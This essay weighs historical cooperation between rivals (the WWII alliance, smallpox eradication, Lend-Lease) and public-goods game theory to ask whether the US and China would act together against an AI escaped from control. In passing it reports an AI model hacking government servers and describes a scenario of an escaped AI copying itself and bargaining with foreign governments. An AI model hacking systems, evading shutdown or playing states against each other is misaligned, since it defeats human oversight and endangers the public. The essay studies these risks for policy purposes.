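# Rival powers facing a shared threat: the historical record and what it suggests about a rogue AI

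## The question and the four cases

States that distrust each other have sometimes worked together against a shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together, and two decades later, during the Cold War, they helped to rid the world of smallpox. At other times, rivals facing a common danger have failed to cooperate, or have joined forces and cheated. Historians, economists and political scientists have long studied why rivals cooperate in some cases and not in others, and some of them now ask about artificial intelligence. If an AI system escaped human control, would rival powers, above all the United States and China, act together against it? How much can we learn about that from how rivals behaved in the past?

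No government has yet had to find out, but smaller incidents have made the question less remote. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that a model made by the American company OpenAI had hacked into Australian government servers (Cory Alpert, *US v China*, The Straits Times, 2026).

A single country would find it hard to handle a serious escape alone, because the system could run on computers in many countries at once. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a response in two steps. Governments would first cut the system off from the data centres, networks and electricity it needs, then eliminate the threat before switching anything back on. Against a system entrenched around the world, this "will require either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". The most severe measures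 on Gruetzemacher's scale, such as shutting down power supplies, would themselves do catastrophic damage. A country that took them alone would bear that damage while its rival still had power.

### Terms

*Rival powers* are states that expect to compete, and perhaps fight, whatever happens to the threat they share. A *shared threat* is a danger that would seriously harm each rival and that neither controls. Nuclear war would ruin both superpowers, but it falls outside this definition because each controls part of the danger. Treaties that limit nuclear arsenals therefore solve a somewhat different problem. A rogue AI is a borderline case because it would probably start out in a laboratory in one of the rival countries and become a shared threat only when it escaped.

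A *rogue AI* is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and everyone else, and that they cannot readily stop. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead defined a "potentially rogue AI" by the harm it could do, as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for governments, uses the term "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. A rogue AI is a case of adversarial loss of control.

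Although the definition includes escapes where regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible", the question concerns only those that people could still reverse. If nobody could regain control, cooperation after the escape would come too late to help. Experts disagree widely about how likely any escape is.

*Defection* means withholding promised or needed help, or using the joint effort to gain an advantage over the partner. *Lasting cooperation* is joint action that continues, despite quarrels, until the partners have dealt with the threat. It still counts as lasting if they become enemies the following year.

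### The hopeful argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to halt the advance of AI before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted an international agreement to do this, which the United States and China would probably have to lead. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) cites seven military coalitions whose members had been rivals or enemies to explain why two such rivals would sign.

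| Coalition | Common enemy | Rivalry among the partners |
|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League, 481–479 BC | Persia | Athens and Sparta competed to lead Greece, and some member cities were at war with each other |
| Holy League, 1571–1573 | Ottoman Empire | Venice and Spain competed for the Mediterranean |
| Crimean War alliance, 1854–1856 | Russia | Britain and France had been enemies until 1815 |
| Allied Powers, 1914–1918 | Central Powers | Russia and Japan had fought a war nine years earlier |
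| Allies, 1939–1945 | Axis | Capitalist democracies and a communist state |
| Second United Front, 1936–1946 | Japan | Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war |
| Coalition against ISIS, 2014–2019 | Islamic State | The United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq, as did Turkey and Kurdish forces elsewhere |

MIRI argues that anyone who considers superintelligence at least as serious a threat as the Nazis should expect that states will have to set aside old grievances. Winston Churchill was a lifelong anti-communist, yet after Germany invaded the Soviet Union he told his country that "the Russian danger is therefore our danger". MIRI also uses the comparison to argue that states will pay for survival. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output, and MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost much less.

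MIRI argues for prevention, which differs from fighting an AI already at large. Prevention requires governments to give up something valuable because of a danger that many people doubt. MIRI considers it plausible that one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other merely has enough doubt to hesitate. An AI's escape might settle some of those doubts, but it would leave much less time to organise anything.

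MIRI concedes that one could reasonably object that the AI threat is not clear, not external or not defeatable. It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, "hopefully" soon enough. It adds that one can easily picture a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a hostile foreign country, and can picture its defeat as well. The first answer is a forecast and the other two rely on imagination, whereas Churchill faced a German army that already existed, so the objections remain largely unanswered.

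An exercise at RAND, an American policy research institute, gives some reason to worry that it may be unclear who is responsible for an attack even after an AI has escaped. Researchers ran the same scenario four times with players who acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players wanted "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A role-playing exercise is weak evidence about what real officials would do, but a government that blames its rival for the attack has no reason to see a shared threat.

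Thomas Greminger, a diplomat who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), asks for less than MIRI does. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails. He points out that states with opposed views of the world have worked together on ozone depletion, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. Even in the past two years, they have agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. "The bar for cooperation need not be high", he writes, and a common perception of threat may be enough to get Washington and Beijing to negotiate.

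It may well be, but agreeing to negotiate doesn't guarantee results, and the outcomes of Greminger's precedents vary a great deal. Governments have largely phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone, while three decades of climate negotiations have not stopped global warming. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites a more recent precedent. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which required neither side to hand anything over to the other.

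Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, goes further and expects rivals to share what they know. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he said in an interview at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai (Yicai Global, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He thinks every country wants to prevent an AI takeover, so any country that found a good method would gladly share it. The worry is that the method would also help the rival build stronger AI. Hinton replies that the techniques for making an AI benevolent "may be moderately independent" of the techniques for making it smarter (Shanghai Municipal Government, *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference*, 2025), so the risk of sharing depends on how independent they are.

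### The sceptical reply

Sceptics can accept that all these coalitions formed and still doubt the conclusion, because rivals have often hoarded, spied and waited while in grave danger. Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an alliance against Germany in the summer of 1939, though all three had reason to fear it. Soviet agents stole the secrets of the American atomic bomb while the two countries were allies against Germany. In 2021 some governments kept more Covid vaccine than they could immediately use while others had almost none.

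The pandemic damaged the hopeful view. Bruce Jones, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, grants that before COVID-19 there were good reasons to expect the major powers to put rivalry aside and manage global threats together. He says those hopes assumed that deep common interests would sustain cooperation, that work on shared problems would build some trust between rivals, and that voters in the United States and Europe would tolerate a strategy that included cooperating with China and Russia. He also warns that tension and competition can arise even when the powers' underlying interests don't make them necessary. If he is right, a common interest in survival would not be enough to secure cooperation. *Little in Common* (2023), a RAND survey of 22 security issues by Cohen, Treyger and colleagues, rated the prospects for American cooperation with either China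 or Russia as "slim".

Some doubts apply to AI specifically. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree with the optimists that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. But they think policymakers without direct experience of such a system are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and so fail to act on that interest. Fear of the rival may also outweigh fear of AI. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

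They also cite the possibility, raised by the researcher Lukas Gloor, that an escaped AI could send copies of itself to foreign governments with a promise to help them dominate the world. This has no counterpart in a pandemic, because a virus cannot bargain with one victim against another the way Hitler did.

Washington and Beijing have at least started to talk. The September 2026 summit produced a formal dialogue on AI. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) considers that dialogue a missed opportunity.

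### Four cases

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and from that December the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were all at war with it. Their alliance lasted until Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Soviet Union joined the war against Japan that August. Within a few years the Soviet Union was on the opposite side of the Cold War from Britain and the United States.

In 1958, when smallpox was still killing millions of people, the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it. An intensified programme began in 1967 under an American director, with support from both superpowers. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

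After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began exchanging intelligence about jihadist groups with governments it otherwise distrusted, mainly Russia and to a lesser extent China. The exchanges continued intermittently for more than two decades as relations worsened. Some, but not all, of the warnings helped stop attacks.

COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020, and the United States, China, Russia and several European countries began developing vaccines, mostly in separate programmes. The first effective ones arrived within a year. Rich countries bought most of the early doses, and COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, delivered fewer doses than planned and delivered them late.

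### What case histories can and cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The smallpox eradication campaign, for example, shows that Cold War enemies could support a joint programme for a decade. Historians can also use archives to follow decisions step by step and see what each side knew, asked for and held back, which they can't learn from a count of alliances.

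General rules are much harder to extract, because the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. For example, a study by CNA, an American research organisation, covers President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial inspection, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61, and the US–Soviet agreement of 1964–66 on nuclear sharing in NATO. CNA concludes that great powers are more likely to start and sustain cooperation on nuclear risks under three conditions: they do not see relative material gains as relevant, their policymakers have long time horizons, and cheating is difficult to conceal. These conditions are plausible, and the study usefully includes a failure, since Moscow rejected Open Skies. But three conditions that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, of which three cases can cover at most three, and four cases at most four.

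We also cannot know what would have happened without cooperation, such as whether smallpox would have survived if Moscow and Washington had refused to work together in 1967. Rivals who act together may each be doing what they would have done alone, in which case their cooperation explains less of the outcome than it seems to.

The worst problem with a list like MIRI's is that it includes only coalitions that formed, seven in this case. To know how often a common danger unites rivals, we would also need to know on how many occasions a coalition might have formed. The list would be the same whether there were eight such occasions, which would strongly support the hopeful argument, or seventy, which would support the sceptics.

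Some of the missing occasions are easy to find. Prussia stayed out of the war of 1805 while Napoleon beat Austria and Russia, and he crushed Prussia the next year. Even in 480 BC, when the Hellenic League was resisting Persia, Argos stood aside and Thebes went over to the invader. The list also doesn't show which partners stayed. Venice left the Holy League in 1573 and Russia left the First World War in 1918, each through a *separate peace*, in which one partner settles with the common enemy and leaves the others to face it.

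The four cases have a wider range of outcomes than MIRI's seven, but they are not a random sample either. All four are famous, and in each at least some governments tried to cooperate. Dangers that rivals never tried to address leave thinner records and attract fewer historians. The wartime alliance is also on MIRI's list, so it isn't new evidence for MIRI's argument. Statistical studies of many alliances can partly correct for these problems, and laboratory experiments can compare how similar groups of people behave with and without a common threat.

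## When a joint task rewards cooperation

The Soviet Union and the United States both supported the smallpox campaign while they had nuclear missiles aimed at each other. To explain why rivals would work together on a disease while racing to build weapons, economists look at the task itself, especially how different countries' efforts combine. A government that holds back hurts itself if the danger can be overcome only when both rivals act, but it can rely on the other's work if one rival's effort protects both.

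Economists call shared protection of this kind a *public good*, because no country can easily exclude another from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce what is left for others. The eradication of smallpox is a standard example, since it protects people in every country from the disease. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the concept could also help with the dangers of advanced AI. The usual problem with public goods is free riding, where a country enjoys the benefit but leaves others to provide it.

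How bad that trouble gets depends on the task. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good don't always add up, as economists had assumed, but can combine in other ways. In an *additive task*, each party's effort reduces the danger a little for everyone, as when countries cut greenhouse gas emissions. A *weakest-link task* succeeds only if every party does its part, like a dike around a circular island, which keeps everyone only as safe as its lowest stretch. A *best-shot task* succeeds if any one party makes a large enough effort, as when one laboratory finds a cure that everyone can use.

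*Scarce protection* is a means of defence, such as an early vaccine dose, that one party can use only if another goes without, so it is not a public good.

### A worked example

Suppose that two identical states will each lose 100 if neither acts against a threat. In the weakest-link version, containing the threat requires each state to pay 20. In the best-shot version, either state can contain it alone by paying 40. In the additive version, each payment of 20 cuts each state's loss by 15, but no payment removes the threat completely. The table shows the total cost to either state, which is what it pays plus what it loses.

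| Task | Both pay | Only this state pays | Only the other pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 20 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Best-shot | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Additive | 90 | 105 | 85 | 100 |

In the weakest-link task, a state that expects its rival to pay has no reason to cheat, because cheating would raise its own cost from 20 to 100. But a state that expects its rival not to pay would waste 20 by paying. The task therefore has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither state can do better by changing course alone: both pay, or neither does. If the chance that the other will pay is *p*, paying costs 20 + 100(1 − *p*) on average and not paying costs 100. Paying is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds 20 percent, which could be true even of rivals who trust each other very little.

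The confidence each state needs in the others rises quickly with the number of states. If ten states all had to contribute, and each decided independently, a state should contribute only if it thought each of the other nine at least 84 percent likely to do so. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, show that once players allow for each other's mistakes, doing the minimum can be the rational choice, and groups in laboratory experiments often end up doing the minimum. Two great powers have an easier problem than a large group, provided the task depends only on them.

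In the best-shot task, the difficulty is instead settling which state pays. Each would rather pay 40 than lose 100, but would most like the other to pay. The stable outcomes are the two in which exactly one state pays, and the example gives no basis for choosing between them. If neither can count on the other, each may gamble by waiting. If a state thinks the other is 60 percent likely to pay, its average loss from waiting is 40, the same as from paying, so it is indifferent between the two. If both states pay with that probability, there is a 16 percent chance that neither does and both lose 100, although either could have prevented this alone.

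In the additive task, a state is better off not paying, whether or not its rival pays, because it would spend 20 to save each of them 15. So neither pays and each loses 100, although each would have lost only 90 if both had paid. This is the *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each side gains by defecting but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A promise to pay doesn't help unless a state would lose something by breaking it, for example through a penalty or because its rival might stop paying in future rounds.

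When protection is scarce, the two states may have nothing to gain jointly. If a stock of vaccine can protect only one of them, the other loses 100 whatever they agree, and any money they spend outbidding each other is an extra loss. They can still cooperate on the separate task of producing more vaccine.

Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in a public good tends to be smaller than usual in weakest-link tasks and larger than usual in best-shot ones. He thought this explained why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. But those people belong to one community and don't normally expect to fight each other afterward.

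Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that international problems are usually milder versions of the pure tasks in the table. In disease control or protection against computer viruses, the smallest effort matters most, but a larger effort elsewhere still does some good. In vaccine research, the best effort matters most, but a second one can also be useful, as with Salk's and Sabin's polio vaccines. A country that gets some protection from its rival's effort alone has less reason to match it. In one of Arce and Sandler's numerical examples, this is enough to turn a mild weakest-link task into a waiting game like the best-shot one.

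### Why smallpox eradication nearly failed

Governments can change the task by changing their goal. The economist Scott Barrett compares controlling an infectious disease with eradicating it. When one country controls a disease, its neighbours import fewer infections and so have less reason to vaccinate their own people, which leads to too little vaccination overall. Eradication fails if the disease survives anywhere, so no country can leave the work to its neighbours. If it succeeds, everyone can stop vaccinating, a saving that control never brings.

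Barrett (2007) therefore argues in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that eradicating smallpox should not have been vulnerable to free riding. The countries that still had the disease stood to gain a great deal by getting rid of it. One estimate puts India's gain at about $150 million a year, against a cost of about $17 million a year during the campaign. But India and some other poor countries lacked the administrative capacity to finish the job, so they needed help from abroad.

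The help was another public good, and in theory free riding should not have endangered that either. The United States had already eliminated smallpox at home but was spending heavily to keep it out. Barrett calculates in *Eradication versus control* that eradication saved it about $150 million a year, mostly in vaccination costs. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that saving was worth about $5 billion, while the whole international bill came to about $100 million. The United States would therefore have received about fifty times what it spent even if it had paid the whole bill itself. For the world, benefits of $1.35 billion a year were worth about $45 billion, or some 450 times the international spending.

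The 450 to 1 ratio leaves out what the affected countries spent themselves, which was about twice what the donors gave. In *Control and Eradication*, Miller, Barrett and Henderson put the ratio at 483 to 1 on international spending alone and 159 to 1 on all spending. The benefit figures are also rough, because they extrapolate from India to all poor countries and from the United States to all rich ones. Barrett had earlier estimated the ratio at about 90 to 1, and even that would give a donor little reason to refuse.

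Yet donors gave very little: their cash contributions totalled less than $200,000 a year in the first seven years of the intensified programme. The United States gave more than any other country, but the campaign met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, stepped in.

Barrett offers two likely explanations. First, the United States may have hoped that others would contribute, and also felt that countries sharing the benefit ought to share the cost. This is the waiting game from the best-shot task. Second, the savings within each country were spread so thinly over the population that nobody had much reason to lobby for eradication, though nobody opposed it. In the models, a state is one player that collects the whole national benefit, but a health minister with other urgent claims on the budget gets hardly any of it.

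Doubt about whether eradication was feasible also played a part, since an expensive campaign against malaria had just failed. But Barrett notes in *Global Disease Eradication* that contributions stayed small even after the smallpox campaign had settled that doubt. The WHO had approved the budget for the intensified programme by only two votes. Barrett concludes that perhaps the greatest achievement of international cooperation ever "was not inevitable" and "very nearly failed". This is a warning about the theory, because it shows that a task can give one rich country ample reason to pay for everything and still come close to failing.

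### The last country

Some diseases would be harder still. In Barrett's model, the critical share of its people that a country must immunise to stop a disease from spreading is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For polio, *R* is about 6, so the critical share is about 83 percent. Every country has to reach its critical share, so the outcome for all depends on the country with the lowest coverage relative to what it needs.

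Barrett shows that eradication can be worth the cost for the world but not for the last country. That country counts only the benefit to itself, although its decision would free the whole world from the disease. It is also already safer because the other countries have succeeded and it no longer imports infections. If its own savings still exceed its costs, it needs only an assurance that the others will finish too, as in the weakest-link row of the table.

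Suppose finishing the job would cost the last country 20, but save it only 15 and the rest of the world another 15. That country is in the same position as a state in the additive task, and it will not pay. If all countries are alike, each would refuse if it were last. So a weakest-link task can also be a prisoners' dilemma. It is not one when each party's own stake exceeds its own cost, as in the earlier example, where the stake was 100 and the cost was 20.

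A richer country can sometimes solve this by paying the reluctant one. Otherwise someone must enforce the agreement, and the WHO has no power to punish a state that ignores it. In the polio campaign, its officials instead tried publicly naming the countries and provinces that fell behind.

### Why large allies pay more

The question of who pays also arises in military alliances, because each ally's forces help deter attacks on all the members. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) describes two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis has twice as much to protect, so if it values another unit of defence at 10, Little Atlantis values it at 5. If the unit costs 10, only Big Atlantis will buy it. In the simplest version of the model, Little Atlantis buys no defence. In a more realistic version, it buys some because its ally's protection leaves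 it with money to spare, but it still contributes less than its share.

The alliance as a whole also buys too little. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much as it wants, the next unit may be worth 9 to it and 4.5 to its ally. Together they value that unit at 13.5, more than its cost of 10, but neither will buy it alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 members of NATO. In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, a moderate link with many exceptions. Portugal had one of the smallest economies but spent the second-largest share because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

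NATO's shared depots and pipelines, for which each member paid a negotiated percentage of every addition, provide a better test. The pattern reversed, with smaller economies tending to pay a larger share of their income. This supports the theory, since the same allies behaved differently under a different payment rule. But the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe and brought money to their host countries, which may explain part of the reversal.

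On this account, a small ally that contributes little may be acting on its interests rather than in bad faith. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that lecturing it would achieve nothing, and recommended that allies agree in advance to share the cost of each addition to their defence. They made an exception for all-out war, when a government may want more defence so badly that it doesn't cut back as an ally adds forces. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew.

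On this view, suspicion between allies can even strengthen their alliance, because countries that fear each other maintain larger forces than the common enemy alone would justify. This applies to divisions and aircraft, which can be used against either the enemy or an ally, but not to information or inspections, which become less available as suspicion grows.

### What the models leave out

Olson and Zeckhauser wrote that a nation "can only lose" when a country that shares its interests falls to an enemy. That was a reasonable assumption for NATO members, but a rival power may be glad to see its partner weakened, as long as the common enemy loses in the end. The table above includes only what each state contributes and its own losses, so it leaves out the worry that a partner will gain more.

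The weakest-link example can also account for fear of the partner. Suppose a state that helps contain the threat must also reveal secrets it values at 50, whether or not its rival does its part. Paying is now worthwhile only if the rival is more than 70 percent likely to pay, up from 20 percent. If the state values the secrets at more than 80, it will refuse even when it is certain that its rival will pay, although the threat is as bad as before and containing it costs no more money.

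Secrecy about contributions causes a different problem. When payments are visible, one state can solve the weakest-link problem by paying first, because its rival then has to choose between paying 20 and losing 100. If the payment is hidden, the rival cannot be sure it was made. In a best-shot task, a state that hides how close it is to a solution may leave its rival waiting for help that isn't coming, or paying for work already done.

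The rivals may also disagree about whether there is a threat. The economists Heijmans and Moura point out that Barrett's 2003 model is a game of perfect information, so the states in it cannot disagree about this. If a state in the weakest-link example thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the threat is real, it should pay only if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to pay. If it thinks the chance is below 20 percent, it should not pay, whatever its rival does. Even a government convinced of the threat has to guess what its rival believes, because its payment is wasted if the rival sees no danger.

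Disputes about a remedy can do the same harm. By 2004 the campaign against polio had cost more than $3 billion and involved some 20 million volunteers. Leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano then refused to take part in a national immunisation day because they believed the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility. As Miller and colleagues recount, WHO officials eventually persuaded them to rejoin, but polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it.

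## The wartime alliance: how it formed and what was pooled

Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on an alliance against Germany in the spring and summer of 1939. Two years later, Britain offered the Soviet Union help on the day Germany invaded it. The governments trusted each other no more in 1941 than in 1939, so greater trust cannot explain the change.

### The failure of 1939

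In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, and Britain then guaranteed Poland against a German attack. Britain had little chance of keeping that promise without Soviet help. On 18 April the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, proposed an alliance of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, with political and military terms to be settled together. France was interested, but the British government took almost four weeks to reply and rejected the proposal.

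According to Hucker's *Public Opinion, the Press, and the Failed Anglo-Franco-Soviet Negotiations of 1939*, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain disliked the Soviet regime and feared that an alliance would end any hope of a settlement with Germany or Italy. Under pressure from France, the newspapers and his own cabinet, he gave way in late May, but he tied the alliance to an article of the League of Nations covenant so that Britain could revise it later. By then Soviet demands were growing. Moscow wanted the alliance to cover the Baltic states and to apply to "indirect aggression", such as a pro-German change of government without an invasion. A broader definition would have given the Red Army more occasions to enter neighbouring countries.

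Britain also negotiated without much urgency. It sent a little-known official to Moscow instead of the foreign secretary, and in August its military mission travelled by slow boat. Chamberlain himself had flown to Germany three times in September 1938 to negotiate with Hitler (Photiadou 2021, *Article Review 1052*). The French prime minister reportedly told the head of the French mission to get an agreement "at any price". But the Red Army could reach Germany only through Poland or Romania, and Poland would not let it in.

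Hitler could offer Stalin much more, because he didn't care what happened to the countries between them. On 23 August Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. Its secret protocol, which the Internet Modern History Sourcebook reproduces, divided eastern Europe into spheres of influence. The Soviet share included Finland, Estonia, Latvia and eastern Poland. Germany also disclaimed any interest in Bessarabia, then part of Romania.

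Each side could also hope that Germany would attack someone else first. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Moscow Center, Britain and France could not decide whether to secure Soviet help or to buy time in the hope that Germany would turn east. Stalin hoped for the reverse, remarking of the warring capitalist states in September 1939 that "we see nothing wrong in their having a good hard fight". He did not expect to fight Germany before the summer of 1942, but France collapsed within weeks and Hitler attacked sooner than he expected. Unlike the two states in the weakest-link example, each government in 1939 thought the other might suffer first and weaken Germany, which made waiting look much safer than it was.

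Historians still argue about who was to blame for the failure of the talks. P. M. H. Bell thought they were bound to fail because the Soviets demanded a sphere of influence that Britain would not grant. Louise Grace Shaw calls Chamberlain's League clause deliberate sabotage. Carley, in *Stalin’s Failed Alliance*, rejects the idea that Stalin had preferred a deal with Hitler. Hucker believes that an alliance was possible for a few weeks, until early June, and that its popularity in the West helped to prevent it. The Soviet ambassador in London read the British press and concluded that the public would force Chamberlain to yield, so Moscow held out for more. The newspapers and diaries Hucker uses are good evidence of what British ministers felt they had to do, but weaker evidence that Stalin would have signed in May.

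### Help within days

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. That evening Churchill, by then prime minister, promised on the radio that "any man or state who fights on against Nazidom will have our aid". He doubted that the Soviet Union could hold out, but Britain had been fighting Germany without France for a year and badly needed another army in the war.

The United States was still neutral, and some of its politicians wanted to benefit from the fighting. Senator Harry Truman suggested helping whichever side was losing so that Germans and Russians would kill as many of each other as possible. President Roosevelt saw Germany as a threat to the United States and chose to help the Soviet Union. He moved quickly to lift the legal obstacles to trade, according to *The Trans-Pacific Lend-Lease Shuttle to the Russian Far East 1941-46* (Drent, 2017). The first British convoy reached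 northern Russia on 31 August, and an American tanker docked at Vladivostok two days later. On 1 October the three governments signed a detailed supply agreement, more than two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

Stalin needed some persuading too. Harrison (1993), in *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945*, notes that Soviet leaders at first preferred a loan to aid, perhaps because they feared that aid might come with conditions. They changed their minds in September, when the Germans were threatening Leningrad and Moscow.

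### How Lend-Lease worked

Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act in March 1941, mainly to supply Britain, which was running out of money to buy American goods. The act let the president send supplies to countries whose defence mattered to the United States and decide on payment later. Roosevelt extended it to the Soviet Union in November.

Four successive protocols governed aid to the Soviet Union. Each listed the exact quantities of every kind of supply that the donors would provide, the first over nine months and the others over a year each. Coakley, in *The Persian Corridor as a Route for Aid to the USSR*, a US Army history, says that no other Lend-Lease commitment worked this way. A clause in each protocol excused failures due to the fortunes of war, but in practice it gave the donors little room to deliver less than they had promised. Soviet officials pressed for everything on the list,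 and Western commanders believed that they could not invade Europe unless the Red Army kept most of the German army busy.

The goods travelled by three main routes, and Harrison's figures for each route's share are below. The remaining 6 percent went through Soviet ports in the eastern Arctic and, near the end of the war, across the Black Sea.

| Route | Share of tonnage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
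| North Atlantic to Murmansk and Archangel | 23% | German submarines, ships and aircraft based in Norway |
| Persian Gulf and overland through Iran | 24% | Poor ports and railways until 1943 |
| Pacific to the Soviet Far East | 47% | Passage through Japanese waters, open only to Soviet ships |

The northern route was the shortest, and by the end of March 1942 the allies had lost only one of the 110 ships that had sailed it. But Hitler had begun moving more of his naval and air strength to Norway in February, and losses mounted in April and May. In September 1942 a convoy with a very heavy escort lost 13 of its 40 or so cargo ships. Britain had already suspended the convoys for July and August, and Churchill and Roosevelt cancelled them again for October and November, while the Germans were fighting their way into Stalingrad.

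The route through Iran was safer, and Britain and the Soviet Union had occupied the country together in August 1941 partly to secure it. But Iran's railway could then carry only 6,000 tons of aid a month, barely one shipload. Soviet officials insisted on the northern route, which was quicker and ended closer to the front. Coakley thinks they also feared a strong British or American position so near their border. The US Army took over the ports and railway in Iran only after the losses of 1942. Its planners estimated that this would take about 110 sailings away from the build-up for an invasion of France. A year later the route was delivering 199,000 tons a month. Distrust was only one cause of the delay. Britain and the United States had also given the work in Iran low priority.

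The United States and Britain delivered about three-quarters of what they had promised under the first two protocols. Under the third, from mid-1943 to mid-1944, the United States exceeded its promises by 30 percent. In May 1944, 578,000 tons left American and Canadian ports, according to the Foreign Economic Administration's *Status of the Soviet Aid Program as of May 31, 1944* (1944). By Harrison's count, 57 percent of all American shipments by value arrived in the second half of 1943 and in 1944.

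The cargo also changed. Early shipments were mostly weapons, many of which Soviet troops thought poorly of. British tanks were not rugged enough for the climate and terrain. From 1943 most of the aid was goods that either the army or the civilian economy could use, such as trucks, machinery, metals, food and fuel. The National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* reports that the Soviets received more than 400,000 trucks and other vehicles, while their own factories built fewer than 200,000 during the war. It also reports about 4.5 million tons of food. In early 1943 American food supplied 17 percent of the Red Army's calories and half its fat.

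### How much the aid was worth

The two sides later disagreed about how much allied aid had mattered. At the end of 1947 Nikolai Voznesensky, who had directed Soviet wartime planning, wrote that allied deliveries came to "only about 4 per cent" of domestic production. He was comparing delivered industrial goods with Soviet industrial output, and he did not make clear which years he meant. Later Soviet writers often quoted the figure as if it covered all aid and the whole economy. The economist Alexander Gerschenkron replied in 1948 that deliveries had not yet peaked in 1942–43, the years Voznesensky discussed, and that an overvalued rouble made imports look smaller than they were.

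Harrison recalculated the figure at constant prices. He found that imports, nearly all of them aid, supplied 10 percent of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942, 14 percent in 1943 and 12 percent in 1944.

Others argue that percentages are the wrong measure, because the Soviet Union could not have won without particular things it received. Stalin reportedly said at the Tehran conference in 1943 that without American machines "we would have lost the war". His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote that without Spam, the American tinned pork, the Soviet Union could not have fed its army. The National WWII Museum concludes that the aid "enabled the victory on the Russian Front".

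Harrison objects that this treats the war effort as a set of building blocks, in which nothing can replace a missing block. Without American trucks, radios and rations, he writes, the Red Army would have relied more on horses, despatch riders, dried fish and stale bread. It would still have been able to move and eat, but it would have been slower and hungrier.

He then estimated what Soviet leaders would have cut. When their resources rose after 1942, they put about half of the increase into defence. If they had cut back in the same proportion, losing all aid and trade would have reduced defence spending over 1942–44 from 342 billion roubles to 308 billion, or by about a tenth. The other half of the loss would have come from investment and civilian consumption, in a country where people were already starving to death.

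These figures probably understate the effect, as Harrison admits. They are based on the assumption that the Soviet economy would have produced just as much without aid, but a weaker army would have recovered less farmland and hungrier workers would have made fewer shells. A truck was also more useful to an advancing army than the horses that the same money could buy. Harrison concludes that without aid everyone on the allied side would have had "a worse war", and that the Soviet Union might have fought only to a stalemate.

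The timing of the aid supports his view over the strongest claims on both sides. The Red Army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in 1941 before much aid had arrived, so Lend-Lease did not save the Soviet Union that winter. Aid peaked after the German defeats at Stalingrad and Kursk, when the Red Army had to cross hundreds of miles of ruined country and needed trucks more than anything else.

### Aid with almost no conditions

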